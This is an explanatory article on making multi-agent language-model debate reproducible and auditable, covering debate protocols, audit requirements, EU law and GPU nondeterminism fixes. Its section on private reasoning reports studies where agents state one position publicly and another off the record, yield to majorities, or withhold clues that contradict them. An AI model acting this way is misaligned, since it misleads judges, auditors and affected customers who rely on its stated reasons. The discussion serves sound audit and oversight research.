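# Can multi-agent debate between language models be made deterministic and auditable?

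## How a debate between language models produces a decision

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer the same question, then read and criticise each other's answers. A fixed rule or a judge turns the result into one decision, the verdict. Each agent is a language model with a prompt that gives it a role, and the agents may be copies of the same model. The arguments they show to each other and to the judge make up the transcript. Researchers proposed the procedure both to help people supervise systems that know more than they do and to get more accurate answers from ordinary models. In either case, whether the transcript explains the verdict, as it appears to, depends on how the text was produced.

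### From probabilities to text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It takes in everything so far (the instructions, the question, any messages from other agents, its own output up to that point) and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

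Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose the next token can only be "dismiss", "investigate" or "escalate", with scores of 2.0, 1.6 and 0.4. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 53%, 36% and 11%. Raising the temperature to 2 makes them more even, at 44%, 36% and 20%, while lowering it to 0.5 shifts probability toward "dismiss", giving 67%, 30% and 3%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 100%. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software skips the random draw and always takes the most likely token.

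At any other temperature, the program draws at random. A random number generator produces a number between 0 and 1, say 0.61. At temperature 1, the first 53% of that interval belongs to "dismiss" and the next 36% to "investigate", so the model writes "investigate", even though "dismiss" was more likely. The generator starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence of random numbers, and therefore the same text if the probabilities are also the same. But neither the seed nor the temperature setting fixes the scores used to calculate those probabilities, which can shift slightly between runs because of the hardware and the serving software.

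The chosen token then becomes part of the input for choosing the next one. One different word early in an answer can therefore change everything after it, and in a debate that answer becomes part of the other agents' input.

### Two debaters and a weaker judge

The older of the two traditions comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. A person can train a system through human feedback, by judging its behaviour, but only if they can tell good behaviour from bad. To address this limit, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for tasks where behaviour is harder to judge.

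1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most useful true information.
5. Each agent's training pushes it to win, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and his co-authors call this an empirical matter and say the claim may hold in some settings and fail in others. They illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, Bob answers Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge knew none of this at the start and would have decided differently after each statement, so the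 game runs until an agent has no further reply that it expects to change the judge's mind.

The transcript of such a debate follows a single line of argument and leaves out nearly everything else that bears on the question (Bali's beaches, Alaska's summers, the fact that it is February). Irving and colleagues treat the entire tree of possible arguments and counterarguments as the reason for the answer. The path shown in the transcript is evidence about that tree, provided both agents play well. The game is a training method, and once training is over the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer, so a model that learned through debate can make a decision about somebody without producing any debate.

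The 2018 paper tested the idea only on images of handwritten digits, with a classifier as the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested it with language models. Two debaters could read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens, but the judge could not. Each debater defended an assigned answer in three rounds of at most 150 words each. Software marked the quotations that exactly matched the story, and the judge was told to trust only those. Language-model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, against 48% and 60% for judges who saw only the question and the two answers. The result supports using debate when the judge lacks information. It may not carry over to judges who have the information but cannot follow the reasoning, and Khan and colleagues note that access to information is only one way for a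 model to be stronger than its supervisor.

In this tradition, the experimenters assign the positions, so a debater's argument is advocacy and does not show what the model would have answered on its own.

### Agents that read each other and revise

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had the more practical aim of reducing false facts and reasoning errors. Several copies of a model, none assigned a side to defend, first answer the question independently. Each copy then receives the others' answers and is asked to use them as additional advice and give an updated answer. This step can be repeated. Most of the experiments used three agents and two rounds. On arithmetic problems, accuracy was 67% for a single agent, 69% for a majority vote over independent answers, and 82% for debate. On school mathematics, the figures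 were 77%, 81% and 85%, and the difference between voting and debate was within the error margins. Both tests used only a hundred problems and a version of GPT-3.5. The agents nearly always ended up agreeing, sometimes on a wrong answer, which they then affirmed with confidence.

There is no judge in this design, and no vote either, as long as the agents converge. Later work usually adds a vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write down the general form. Agent $i$ gives a first answer $y_{i,0}$ to question $x$. In each later round $t$ it gives a new answer that depends on the question and on the set $\mathcal{R}_i^{(t)}$ of previous-round answers visible to it:

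$$y_{i,t} = \mathcal{D}\left(x; \mathcal{R}_i^{(t)}\right)$$

After $T$ rounds a voting function $\mathcal{V}$ returns the most frequent of the $N$ final answers, $y_T = \mathcal{V}(y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{N,T})$. (How much the rounds add to a vote on the first answers is in dispute, and Choi and his co-authors think it is little.)

The vote $\mathcal{V}$ only counts the final answers, so anyone who has them can redo it by hand. The uncertainty comes from the sampling, described above, in the model calls that produce those answers. If a language-model judge replaces the vote, the last step becomes a model call and also depends on sampling.

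In practice, the line between voting and judging is less clear. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), three agents proposed solutions to logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, argued, adjusted their own answers and voted. A separate supervisor model broke ties. In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), two models argue over questions about cause and effect, with no judge and at most four messages. The program picks the first speaker at random. If the models still disagree after the fourth message, the second speaker's last answer stands. A third, much smaller model then extracts the "yes" or "no" from the reply. Vamosi and Forkert checked fifty extractions by hand and found no mistakes, though fifty is a small sample for a dataset of 10,112 questions. The random choice of first speaker and the extraction are not part of either model's argument, but either step could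 change the verdict.

Debate among copies of one model also depends partly on randomness. Three copies with the same prompt at temperature zero should, in principle, all write the same answer and have nothing to discuss. Designers who want temperature zero have to get disagreement from different models or roles instead. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) mostly paired different models to spot errors in another model's work. They set the temperature to zero "for reproducibility" and then repeated part of the comparison at temperature 1 with ten different seeds. With their own protocol and one pair of models, the average score over three tasks was 83.5, with a spread of 1.6 points. The spread was 3.9 points on the least stable task. These scores are averages over hundreds of verdicts, so they can stay steady while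 individual verdicts flip in both directions.

### Private reasoning and public argument

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. They generate this private reasoning token by token, like the rest of their output, and the program that runs the model controls who can see it. The public argument is the text the program passes to the other agents and the judge.

Published protocols often pass on only a debater's argument and withhold its private reasoning. Chen and colleagues' debater prompt has one field for thinking and one for the argument, and it states that the judge sees only the argument. In the thinking field, the debater must devise two to four decisive tests, run them against both sides, and plan a revision if its own side fails one. In the argument field, it must report the tests and their results within a word limit. Software checks the quotations, but nothing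 in the protocol compares the two fields, so the debater could omit a failed test without the judge being able to tell. In Vamosi and Forkert's setup, the opponent receives a concise rationale and a final answer. The program withholds the full reasoning trace because it is wordy and full of discarded ideas, but saves it for later analysis, so an inspector can still read it.

The transcript can leave out other material too. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a private scratchpad. For their main results, they also had each debater generate sixteen candidate arguments, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade. Only that argument appears in the transcript, and the judge never learns that the other fifteen existed.

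An agent's public and private positions sometimes differ. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had pairs of agents discuss a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript, and asked at every turn for a public statement and an off-the-record reply that the other agent would never see. Without added social pressure, the targeted agent's two positions differed in about 3% of cases. When the prompt made visible disagreement risky, for instance because the other party would later matter to the agent's career, the figure rose to roughly 40%. Under one form of pressure, it was 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, found the same kind of gap in team tasks, where agents sometimes gave the majority's answer in public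 but a different one when queried in isolation. Reasoning models also disclosed clues that supported their own answer and withheld those that contradicted it.

The two experiments show that a model's stated position can change when it is told it has a different audience, which is awkward for anyone who relies on a transcript. Neither group claims to have found out what the models really believe. The off-the-record reply is another output, produced by a separate call with a different stated audience, and is not the reasoning that led to the public statement.

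### A constructed example: the bank alert

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A bank's monitoring software flags a payment of 9,200 euros to a new recipient abroad, made an hour after someone changed the phone number on the account. The bank must dismiss the alert, investigate it by having an employee call the customer, or escalate it by freezing the account and passing the case to its financial-crime team. The bank leaves the choice to three agents and a judge, all language models.

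| Call | Model | What it reads | Public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A | the alert file | investigate |
| 2 | Agent B | the alert file | dismiss |
| 3 | Agent C | the alert file | escalate |
| 4 | Agent A | the file and all three first arguments | investigate |
| 5 | Agent B | the file and all three first arguments | escalate |
| 6 | Agent C | the file and all three first arguments | escalate |
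| 7 | Judge | the file and all six public arguments | escalate |

That makes seven model calls. The first three do not depend on each other, calls 4 to 6 depend on all of the first three, and the judge's call depends on all six. Agent B first argued that the customer had sent a similar sum abroad the year before, but in call 5 it writes that the new phone number outweighs this. Suppose that B's private reasoning in call 5 never mentions the phone number and notes only that the other two agents both recommend that the bank act. The judge does not see that reasoning, so B appears to have yielded to a good argument, and the judge escalates.

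The customer, whose card no longer works, asks the bank for an explanation and receives the transcript, as does an inspector from the regulator. If the bank ran the same alert through the same seven calls tomorrow, would it freeze the account again, or did the result depend on one random draw in call 2? Does the transcript show what these models actually wrote in response to these prompts, or could someone have edited it afterwards? Did the phone number decide the case, as B and the judge both write, or would B have moved towards any majority and the judge have followed? Was the verdict right? If the customer made the payment herself, the bank was wrong to freeze her account, even if the same verdict would come back every time and the transcript is genuine.

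## What "auditable" requires

Calling a decision auditable makes little sense without saying which claim about it someone wants to test. The bank could claim that the judge model read all six arguments about the frozen account, that nobody edited the transcript afterwards, that the new phone number decided the case, and that every customer gets the same procedure. The regulator's inspector might confirm from server logs in an afternoon that the model read all six arguments, but never establish whether the phone number decided the case.

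A decision is auditable with respect to a claim if the operator has recorded it in enough detail, and given an independent party enough access to the record, for that party to test the claim against evidence and a standard. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses the word similarly. It defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against predefined standards, and auditability as whatever in a system and its surrounding organisation makes such an evaluation possible. It quotes the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called auditing "an active process of making things auditable". In a debate between models, for example, an inspector can examine the judge's prompt only if someone saved it.

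### Transparent, explainable, reproducible, contestable, accountable

People often use these five words as if they meant auditable. Each can be true of a decision that nobody can audit.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that transparency, the availability of information about a system, does not by itself make a decision process accountable. In its example, a lottery operator publishes the program and the list of entrants, but the program takes fresh random numbers from the computer at every run, so nobody can confirm that it produced the announced winners. A process can also be accountable without public disclosure. A tax authority may have to hide its rule for choosing whom to investigate, since evaders would adapt to it, but a court can still examine the rule in private.

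A decision is explainable if people can get an account of it that they understand. The bank's customer understands "your phone number had just changed", but if the bank has deleted its records of the seven model calls, no one can find out whether that was the reason. If a lender keeps its scoring model and every input and output, an examiner can check whether all applicants went through the same model, even if no one can put the model's rule into words.

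Reproducibility means that repeating a procedure gives the same result. An operator can achieve this privately, rerunning a decision many times without letting an outsider observe.

A decision is contestable if the affected person can challenge it and get it changed. If a bank has an employee review the payment afresh for every customer who complains, ignoring what the models wrote, a customer may well get her account back without anybody learning why the bank froze it. By contrast, someone who loses a verifiable lottery can check the draw but has nothing to appeal against if it was correct.

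Accountability means that somebody answers for the outcome. A bank that compensates every customer it wrongly blocks is accountable in that sense, even without an audit. An inspector working from a perfect record may also find a serious fault that nobody has the power to punish.

### Seven requirements

*International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish edition of the international standard on audit evidence, requires auditors to obtain enough relevant and reliable evidence. The standard, published by Ireland's accounting supervisor, IAASA, covers only financial statements, so applying it to model decisions is an analogy. The analogy is fairly close because financial auditors have long had to judge companies from papers those companies produced, and the operator of a debate also produces nearly all the evidence about it. Seven requirements follow from this standard and from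 the scholarship on auditing algorithms, though no single source lists them in this form. Some claims need only a few of them. For example, an inspector can test whether anyone edited the transcript without knowing what caused the verdict.

An *authentic record* contains what the models actually received and wrote, which rules out edited transcripts and runs invented afterwards. Kroll and colleagues point out that logs are ordinary files, so whoever controls the computer can rewrite them to show events that never happened. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades records by who could have altered them unnoticed. An agent's own account of what it did gets the lowest grade, and logs the provider controls get the next lowest. Signatures, outside witnesses and special hardware can raise the grade.

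A *complete record* includes everything that bears on the claim. IAASA's standard requires auditors to seek evidence that a company's information is complete as well as accurate. In its example, an auditor who suspects that a company has understated its debts won't find the missing ones by checking those in its books, and has to look at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. Similarly, all seven calls in the bank's record could be genuine even if the bank ran the debate four times and kept the run it liked. Only something outside the record, such as the model provider's bills, would reveal the other runs. A complete record of Khan and colleagues' experiment would also include the fifteen rejected drafts behind each argument.

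A genuine record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company that checked 3,413 public addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read them only in part. Of those, 74 returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its instrument would read. A digital fingerprint of such a reading would be correct, but it would be evidence only about the beginning of the file. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the operator excluded and why. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording a system's reasoning, with fields for the claim, the evidence, the tests, the failures and what is still missing. It also requires a record before any lasting change, so the bank's software could not freeze an account until it had written one. Chang and Chang leave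 evaluation of this design to future work.

*Known system identity* means that the examiner can establish which models, versions, prompts, settings and tools produced the verdict, including the small program that reads the judge's answer. It rules out certifying one system and running another. Kroll and colleagues report that many American jurisdictions did this with voting machines, running updated, uncertified software in place of the certified version. A name and version number are not enough to identify a system, since a package can keep both while silently loading fewer rules than it should.

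Auditors use *re-performance* to mean independently carrying out a procedure that the company originally carried out itself. They distinguish it from recalculation, which only checks the arithmetic, such as by recounting the agents' final votes. Re-performing the debate means running all seven calls again. Requiring re-performance rules out a verdict supported only by the operator's word. How closely the new result must match the original depends on the claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of leading AI companies, extends the idea to audits themselves, recommending that their documentation let another auditor reproduce the approach and verify the results.

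*Attribution of the verdict to its causes* requires evidence of what changed the verdict, so an inspector cannot take the displayed reasons on trust. Asking a model to explain its decision resembles what auditors call inquiry, and under IAASA's standard inquiry alone is ordinarily not enough to show that a material misstatement is absent. A better test is to change one input and run the decision again. Kroll and colleagues suggest checking whether a credit score would stay the same with the applicant's gender reversed, and the inspector could likewise remove the changed phone number from the alert file. This test also has limits. In one experiment they discuss, changing a user's gender changed the advertisements the user saw, but the researchers could not identify the mechanism or tell whether the effect would hold beyond their data. Whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation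 is a separate question.

A *stated standard* fixes what counts as passing before the result is known, so that no one can choose the criterion afterwards. The bank's standard might be that software may freeze an account only when there are two independent signs of fraud. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria for frontier AI companies. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews the literature on auditing systems with several interacting parts, which include debates. It finds that fewer than 5% of the documents refer to an established standard or certification and that most of the audits lack an external, independent auditor. More than 66% of those audits are concepts or proposals, so the figures describe a young research field better than commercial practice.

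*Access for an independent examiner* rules out self-assessment and archives that outsiders cannot open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, the ability to query a system and see its outputs, as the minimum for an informative audit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more. Both can be right, since an inspector who could only query the bank's debate from outside could learn how often its verdicts vary, but not whether the judge received all six arguments. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls on auditors with partial access to state its limits explicitly and keep each finding traceable to its evidence.

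Independence is harder to define than access. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for organisations to audit their own systems. Such audits can catch faults early, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard them as credible and independent, partly because companies rarely communicate the results.

When the examiner is itself a language model, it may also share the blind spots of the system it examines, whoever pays for it. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey statistics for this. If the mistakes of $n$ reviewers have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the reviewers are worth

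$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of reviewers is worth more than two. They cite a measurement in which nine model judges from seven families carried roughly two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring generated text, and Ghanem and Al-Bander say themselves that the figure may not transfer to audits. They also calculate what an internal audit would add if it used a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs. Of the missed faults it could see at all, it would surface and report 5.9%. That number comes from assumed rates, and it runs from 2.0% to 15.7% as the assumptions vary, but it does suggest that a regulator should not check the bank's debate with the bank's own model.

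### A hash, a lottery and a jury

Suppose an office decides on permits by hashing the applicant's name. A hash function is a fixed formula that turns any text into a long, random-looking number, and the same text always gives the same number. If the number is even, the applicant gets the permit. As long as the office publishes the formula, anyone can recompute any decision and know exactly what caused it. But there is no good reason for the rule, since the hash of a name has no bearing on whether someone should have a permit. The office would pass an audit of whether it applied the announced rule to everyone, but fail any audit that considered merit. Kroll and colleagues call consistent application of announced rules procedural regularity, and they stress that it does not make the rules good policy.

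Now suppose the office keeps the formula secret and has a language model write a paragraph of sensible reasons under each decision. The decisions would be as repeatable as before, and storing and reusing the paragraphs would make the reasons repeatable too, but the reasons would not describe how the office decided.

The United States gives out 50,000 immigrant visas a year by lottery. When Kroll and colleagues proposed a redesign, the program appeared to take its random numbers from the operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw. The 2012 lottery had at first reported wrong results because of programming errors and lax management.

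1. Before the draw, the State Department publishes commitments to its program and to the applications. A commitment is a short string computed from a file, and it works like a sealed envelope: it reveals nothing about the contents, but nobody can swap them later without detection.
2. The department also commits to a random value of its own.
3. A public ceremony or outside organisations supply further random values, and the combination becomes the seed.
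4. The program derives every random choice from that seed.
5. The department publishes a mathematical proof that the committed program, applied to the committed applications, gives the announced winners. The proof reveals no applicant's data.

Nobody can predict or steer who wins, and anyone can check the winners afterwards. The completeness of the record remains a gap because, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, it is technically difficult to prove that the department did not add invented applicants.

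Nobody can repeat a jury trial. The jurors cannot unhear the evidence, and twelve other people might decide otherwise. In common-law countries jurors deliberate in private and usually give no reasons. An appeal court can nevertheless examine a good deal: the transcript of the hearing, the evidence that the judge let in or kept out, the instructions to the jury, and whether the evidence could support the verdict at all. It cannot normally find out which witness the jury believed, or why. (A judge sitting alone usually writes a reasoned judgment. This gives the appeal court more to examine, though it is still the judge's own account.)

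| Requirement | Published hash rule | Lottery with committed seed | Jury trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic record | anyone can recompute it | commitments expose later changes | official court record |
| Complete record | yes, if the office lists every applicant | invented entrants are hard to rule out | hearing yes, deliberation no |
| Known system identity | the formula | the committed program | the court knows who sat on the jury |
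| Re-performance | exact | exact, from the seed | impossible |
| Attribution to causes | the name alone | the seed and the entries | mostly hidden |
| Stated standard | the announced rule; no standard of merit | equal chances under the statute | the law and the judge's instructions |
| Independent access | anyone | anyone, through the proof | the appeal court |

### Whether an audit needs determinism

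These cases suggest that determinism is neither necessary nor sufficient for an audit. The permit office gives the same answer every time, but its reasons are invented, so determinism would not keep an examiner who had only its outputs from being misled. Determinism is also not necessary, because courts review jury verdicts that nobody can repeat, though only for claims about the procedure and the evidence.

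The lottery supports this argument less than it seems to. Its outcome is random only until the seed is revealed. After that, the draw is as deterministic as the hash, so outsiders can check it. A recorded seed is less useful for checking a debate between language models, because the scores behind each random draw can change between runs.

The best reply to the argument is that without re-performance an examiner has to rely on the operator's record. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a decision that depends on a coin weighted to land heads 99 times in 100. If the decision-maker reports tails, nobody can show that the result was improper, because tails does sometimes come up. A computer can also repeat the draw thousands of times in minutes until it gets the preferred result. A bank whose debate would dismiss a certain alert once in a hundred runs could keep running it until it did, then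 file an authentic record of the last run. Juries are a poor precedent for a procedure that software can repeat in private, because trials are slow, expensive and mostly public, so courts can't rerun them in the same way.

This reply is correct about single verdicts, but it does not show that reruns must match exactly. Suppose the inspector takes fifty alerts of one kind, reruns each many times, and finds that the debate dismisses such alerts in about 2% of runs. If the bank archived its runs honestly, the archive should contain about one dismissal among the fifty. If it contains twenty, either the bank has been choosing which runs to keep or its system differed in some way from the one the inspector reran. The inspector can establish this without bitwise determinism, but cannot tell from the reruns which of the twenty dismissals came from an honest first run.

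To settle that for a single verdict, the examiner needs either an exact rerun or evidence that did not come from the operator. Financial auditors often use outside evidence. IAASA's standard lists re-performance as one of several procedures, alongside written confirmation from third parties, and it treats evidence from independent outside sources as generally more reliable. If the model provider confirmed that it served exactly seven calls for the alert, the examiner would have good reason to think the bank ran the debate only once. But a bank that runs the models on its own machines has no outside provider to confirm the number of calls.

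### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes some of these requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires that such systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, normally the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to do the same and to monitor the system's operation. Article 86 gives a person whom a decision affects legally, or in a similarly significant way, the right to have the deployer explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

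That leaves several of the seven requirements unaddressed. Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that Article 12 requires logging but does not require the logs to be tamper-evident. None of the four articles requires decisions to be repeatable, and Article 86 does not require evidence that the factors in the explanation influenced the model. The logs may also be gone by the time a customer complains in the seventh month, unless other rules require longer storage.

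The logging duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law from June 2026, postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. It is less clear how the postponement affects Article 86, because that article is in a separate part of the Act, among the provisions on remedies. The bank in the example may be exempt from these duties altogether, because Annex III covers systems that assess creditworthiness but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud.

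All this concerns records of particular decisions, but other audits examine the company that builds the models. Illinois SB 315 deals with audits of AI developers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outside auditors examine the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. A developer could pass such an audit even if nobody had examined the seven calls that froze one customer's account. Audits can also cover a single tool. Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, which compare how a tool treats different groups of applicants. An employer can pass with balanced figures and still be unable to show why the tool rejected a particular applicant.

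## Getting the same output twice from one model

Rerunning a debate exactly is one of the few ways to check whether it produced a particular verdict. The smallest part of a rerun is a single model call, such as call 2, in which agent B reads the alert file and recommends dismissing it. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed doesn't make the call repeatable, because the model's scores can still shift between runs because of how computers round numbers when they add them.

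### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, illustrates the resulting loss of precision with a format that holds only three digits. Both 1230 and 23.4 fit, but their sum, 1253.4, needs five digits, so the computer stores 1250.

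How much it loses depends on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer,

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first calculation, 0.1 is too small to change any digit of $10^{20}$ that the computer keeps, so it is lost before the subtraction. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Thinking Machines also added a set of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the true total is zero.

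A language model performs billions of additions for every token it generates. If the computer always did them in the same order, the rounding errors would be the same and the scores would repeat exactly. When the scores differ between runs, something must have changed the order.

### Batch size rather than timing

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working in parallel. Some GPU programs add the cores' results in whatever order the cores finish, which depends on tiny differences in timing. This is a common explanation for why a model's output varies, but Thinking Machines points out that the programs that generate text almost never work this way. Multiplying the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives the same bits every time.

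The main cause is batching. To keep the GPU busy, a server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of this batch changes from moment to moment with the load. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work differently depending on how much of it there is. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, illustrate this with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on two processors. If it has only one row, it splits the row so that both processors have something to do, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If it has four rows, it gives each processor whole rows and adds each one from left to right, computing $((a+b)+c)+d$. For the row 0.1, $10^{20}$, $-10^{20}$, 0.1, adding from left to right gives 0.1 and splitting the row gives 0. (The correct answer is 0.2.)

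The number of other requests affects the order of the additions and therefore the last digits of the scores, although no information passes between customers' requests. The server's engineers can call it deterministic because it would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same requests in the same batches. That doesn't help the bank much, because the bank sees only its own request and can't know how busy the server was when it sent the alert.

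Outputs can differ even when a request runs alone. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt repeatedly on an NVIDIA H100 GPU at temperature zero, with no other requests in the batch, and got different texts. The cause was the default software for attention, the step in which a model weighs the earlier tokens against each other. When they disabled that software, the outputs matched exactly. An operator should therefore check that a request gives the same output every time it runs alone before looking into the effects of batching.

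### From a rounding error to a different text

A difference in the last digit usually changes nothing, because one token is well ahead of the others, but it can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In the H100 runs, a score at the 280th step changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the ranking of two tokens, and the texts diverged from there. This was the smallest change possible from that score in BF16, the 16-bit number format that Qi and colleagues used.

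A rounding difference can change the output even when the seed is fixed. In the earlier example, "dismiss" had a score of 2.0 and took up the first 53.4% of the interval at temperature 1. Suppose the seed produces the draw 0.535, which falls outside that share, so the model writes "investigate". If a rounding difference raises the score to the next BF16 value, about 2.016, the share of "dismiss" grows to 53.8%, and the same draw produces "dismiss".

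Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

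Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how far texts drift apart after such a split. They ran 350 requests through a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one at a time, then repeated them on a server that was handling other requests. Each answer was 512 tokens long. Typically the two versions agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed throughout, but after the first mismatch most diverged again almost at once. (Counting matching tokens says little about meaning, since two texts can make the same point in different words.)

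A single token rarely flips, but a long text has many tokens that could. If one token in a thousand flipped, a 500-token answer would change in about 39% of reruns. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, so their output would change more often.

Some of these changes affect what a system does. Qi and colleagues tested 188 queries from a benchmark in which a model must call the right software function with the right inputs. For two of the queries, about 1%, the function call changed when only the batch layout changed. If the bank's judge froze accounts through such a call, a change like this could determine whether a customer's card worked.

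### Making the order repeatable

The simplest remedy is to process each request alone, but this wastes most of the GPU's capacity. Higher-precision number formats also help, though Zhao and colleagues cite work by Jiayi Yuan and others in which these formats reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it.

**Batch-invariant kernels.** Thinking Machines instead rewrote the kernels so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Only normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention needed rewriting, because only they sum long rows of numbers. Attention was the hardest. An ordinary kernel divides the stored tokens evenly into a varying number of parts, so 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250 on one occasion and a different number of parts on another. The new kernel fixes the size of the parts, so it always divides 1,000 tokens into three parts of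 256 and one of 232.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The speed test used a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, so its timings do not apply to the Feynman experiment. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The company had put little effort into optimising the kernels.

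The two best-known open-source programs for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes based on this idea. SGLang's developers described theirs within two weeks, in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the kernels that the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote for its V4 models. Two of them handle attention during text generation: one keeps each text on a single processor of the GPU, and the other spreads a text over several processors when some would otherwise sit idle. Both add numbers in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing a single bit of the output. DeepSeek calls the remaining overhead of these two kernels "negligible" but gives no measurements. It claims that its matrix multiplication kernels match or beat the usual fast method in most major cases.

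**Checking afterwards.** LLM-42, the method of Gond and colleagues, keeps the ordinary kernels and corrects their output.

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it with other requests, and produces the first token.
2. It generates a stretch of further tokens, for example 64, in whatever batches the load requires.
3. The same model then recomputes that stretch in a checking pass of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
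4. If the tokens agree, the server releases them. At a mismatch, it keeps the tokens before that point, takes the checking pass's token instead of the wrong one, and generates the rest again.

The check is fairly fast because the candidate tokens already exist and the model can process them in parallel. The server also overwrites the intermediate results it stored during generation with those from the check. Otherwise, small numerical differences would carry over into the next stretch even if all the tokens had matched. In one set of tests, more than half the requests needed no correction.

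LLM-42's main advantage is that it checks only the requests marked as deterministic. When Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests, one of which needed determinism, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch from 931 tokens per second to 415, while LLM-42 ran at 911. A bank could therefore mark its fraud-alert requests as deterministic and leave its customer-service chatbot's requests unmarked. But the prototype cannot reuse stored results for text that several prompts share. This would be a drawback in a debate, where the agents repeatedly read the same alert file.

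**Fixing the shape of the batch.** CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt alone, then generates in a batch of fixed size (256 in their experiments), filling any empty places with masked dummy entries. It ties random draws to the request rather than to its place in the batch, so a seed still works when the request moves. The method is efficient when most places are full. With only one active request, it was slower than vLLM's deterministic mode once the batch had more than 64 places.

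Zhao and colleagues tested CoRun's determinism on three large models, with 32 prompts each and at most eight output tokens per prompt. This is very short, given that the Feynman answers first diverged at the 103rd token. But the researchers also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly, which can reveal a rounding difference before it changes a word. They also give a proof, which depends on the kernels behaving as assumed.

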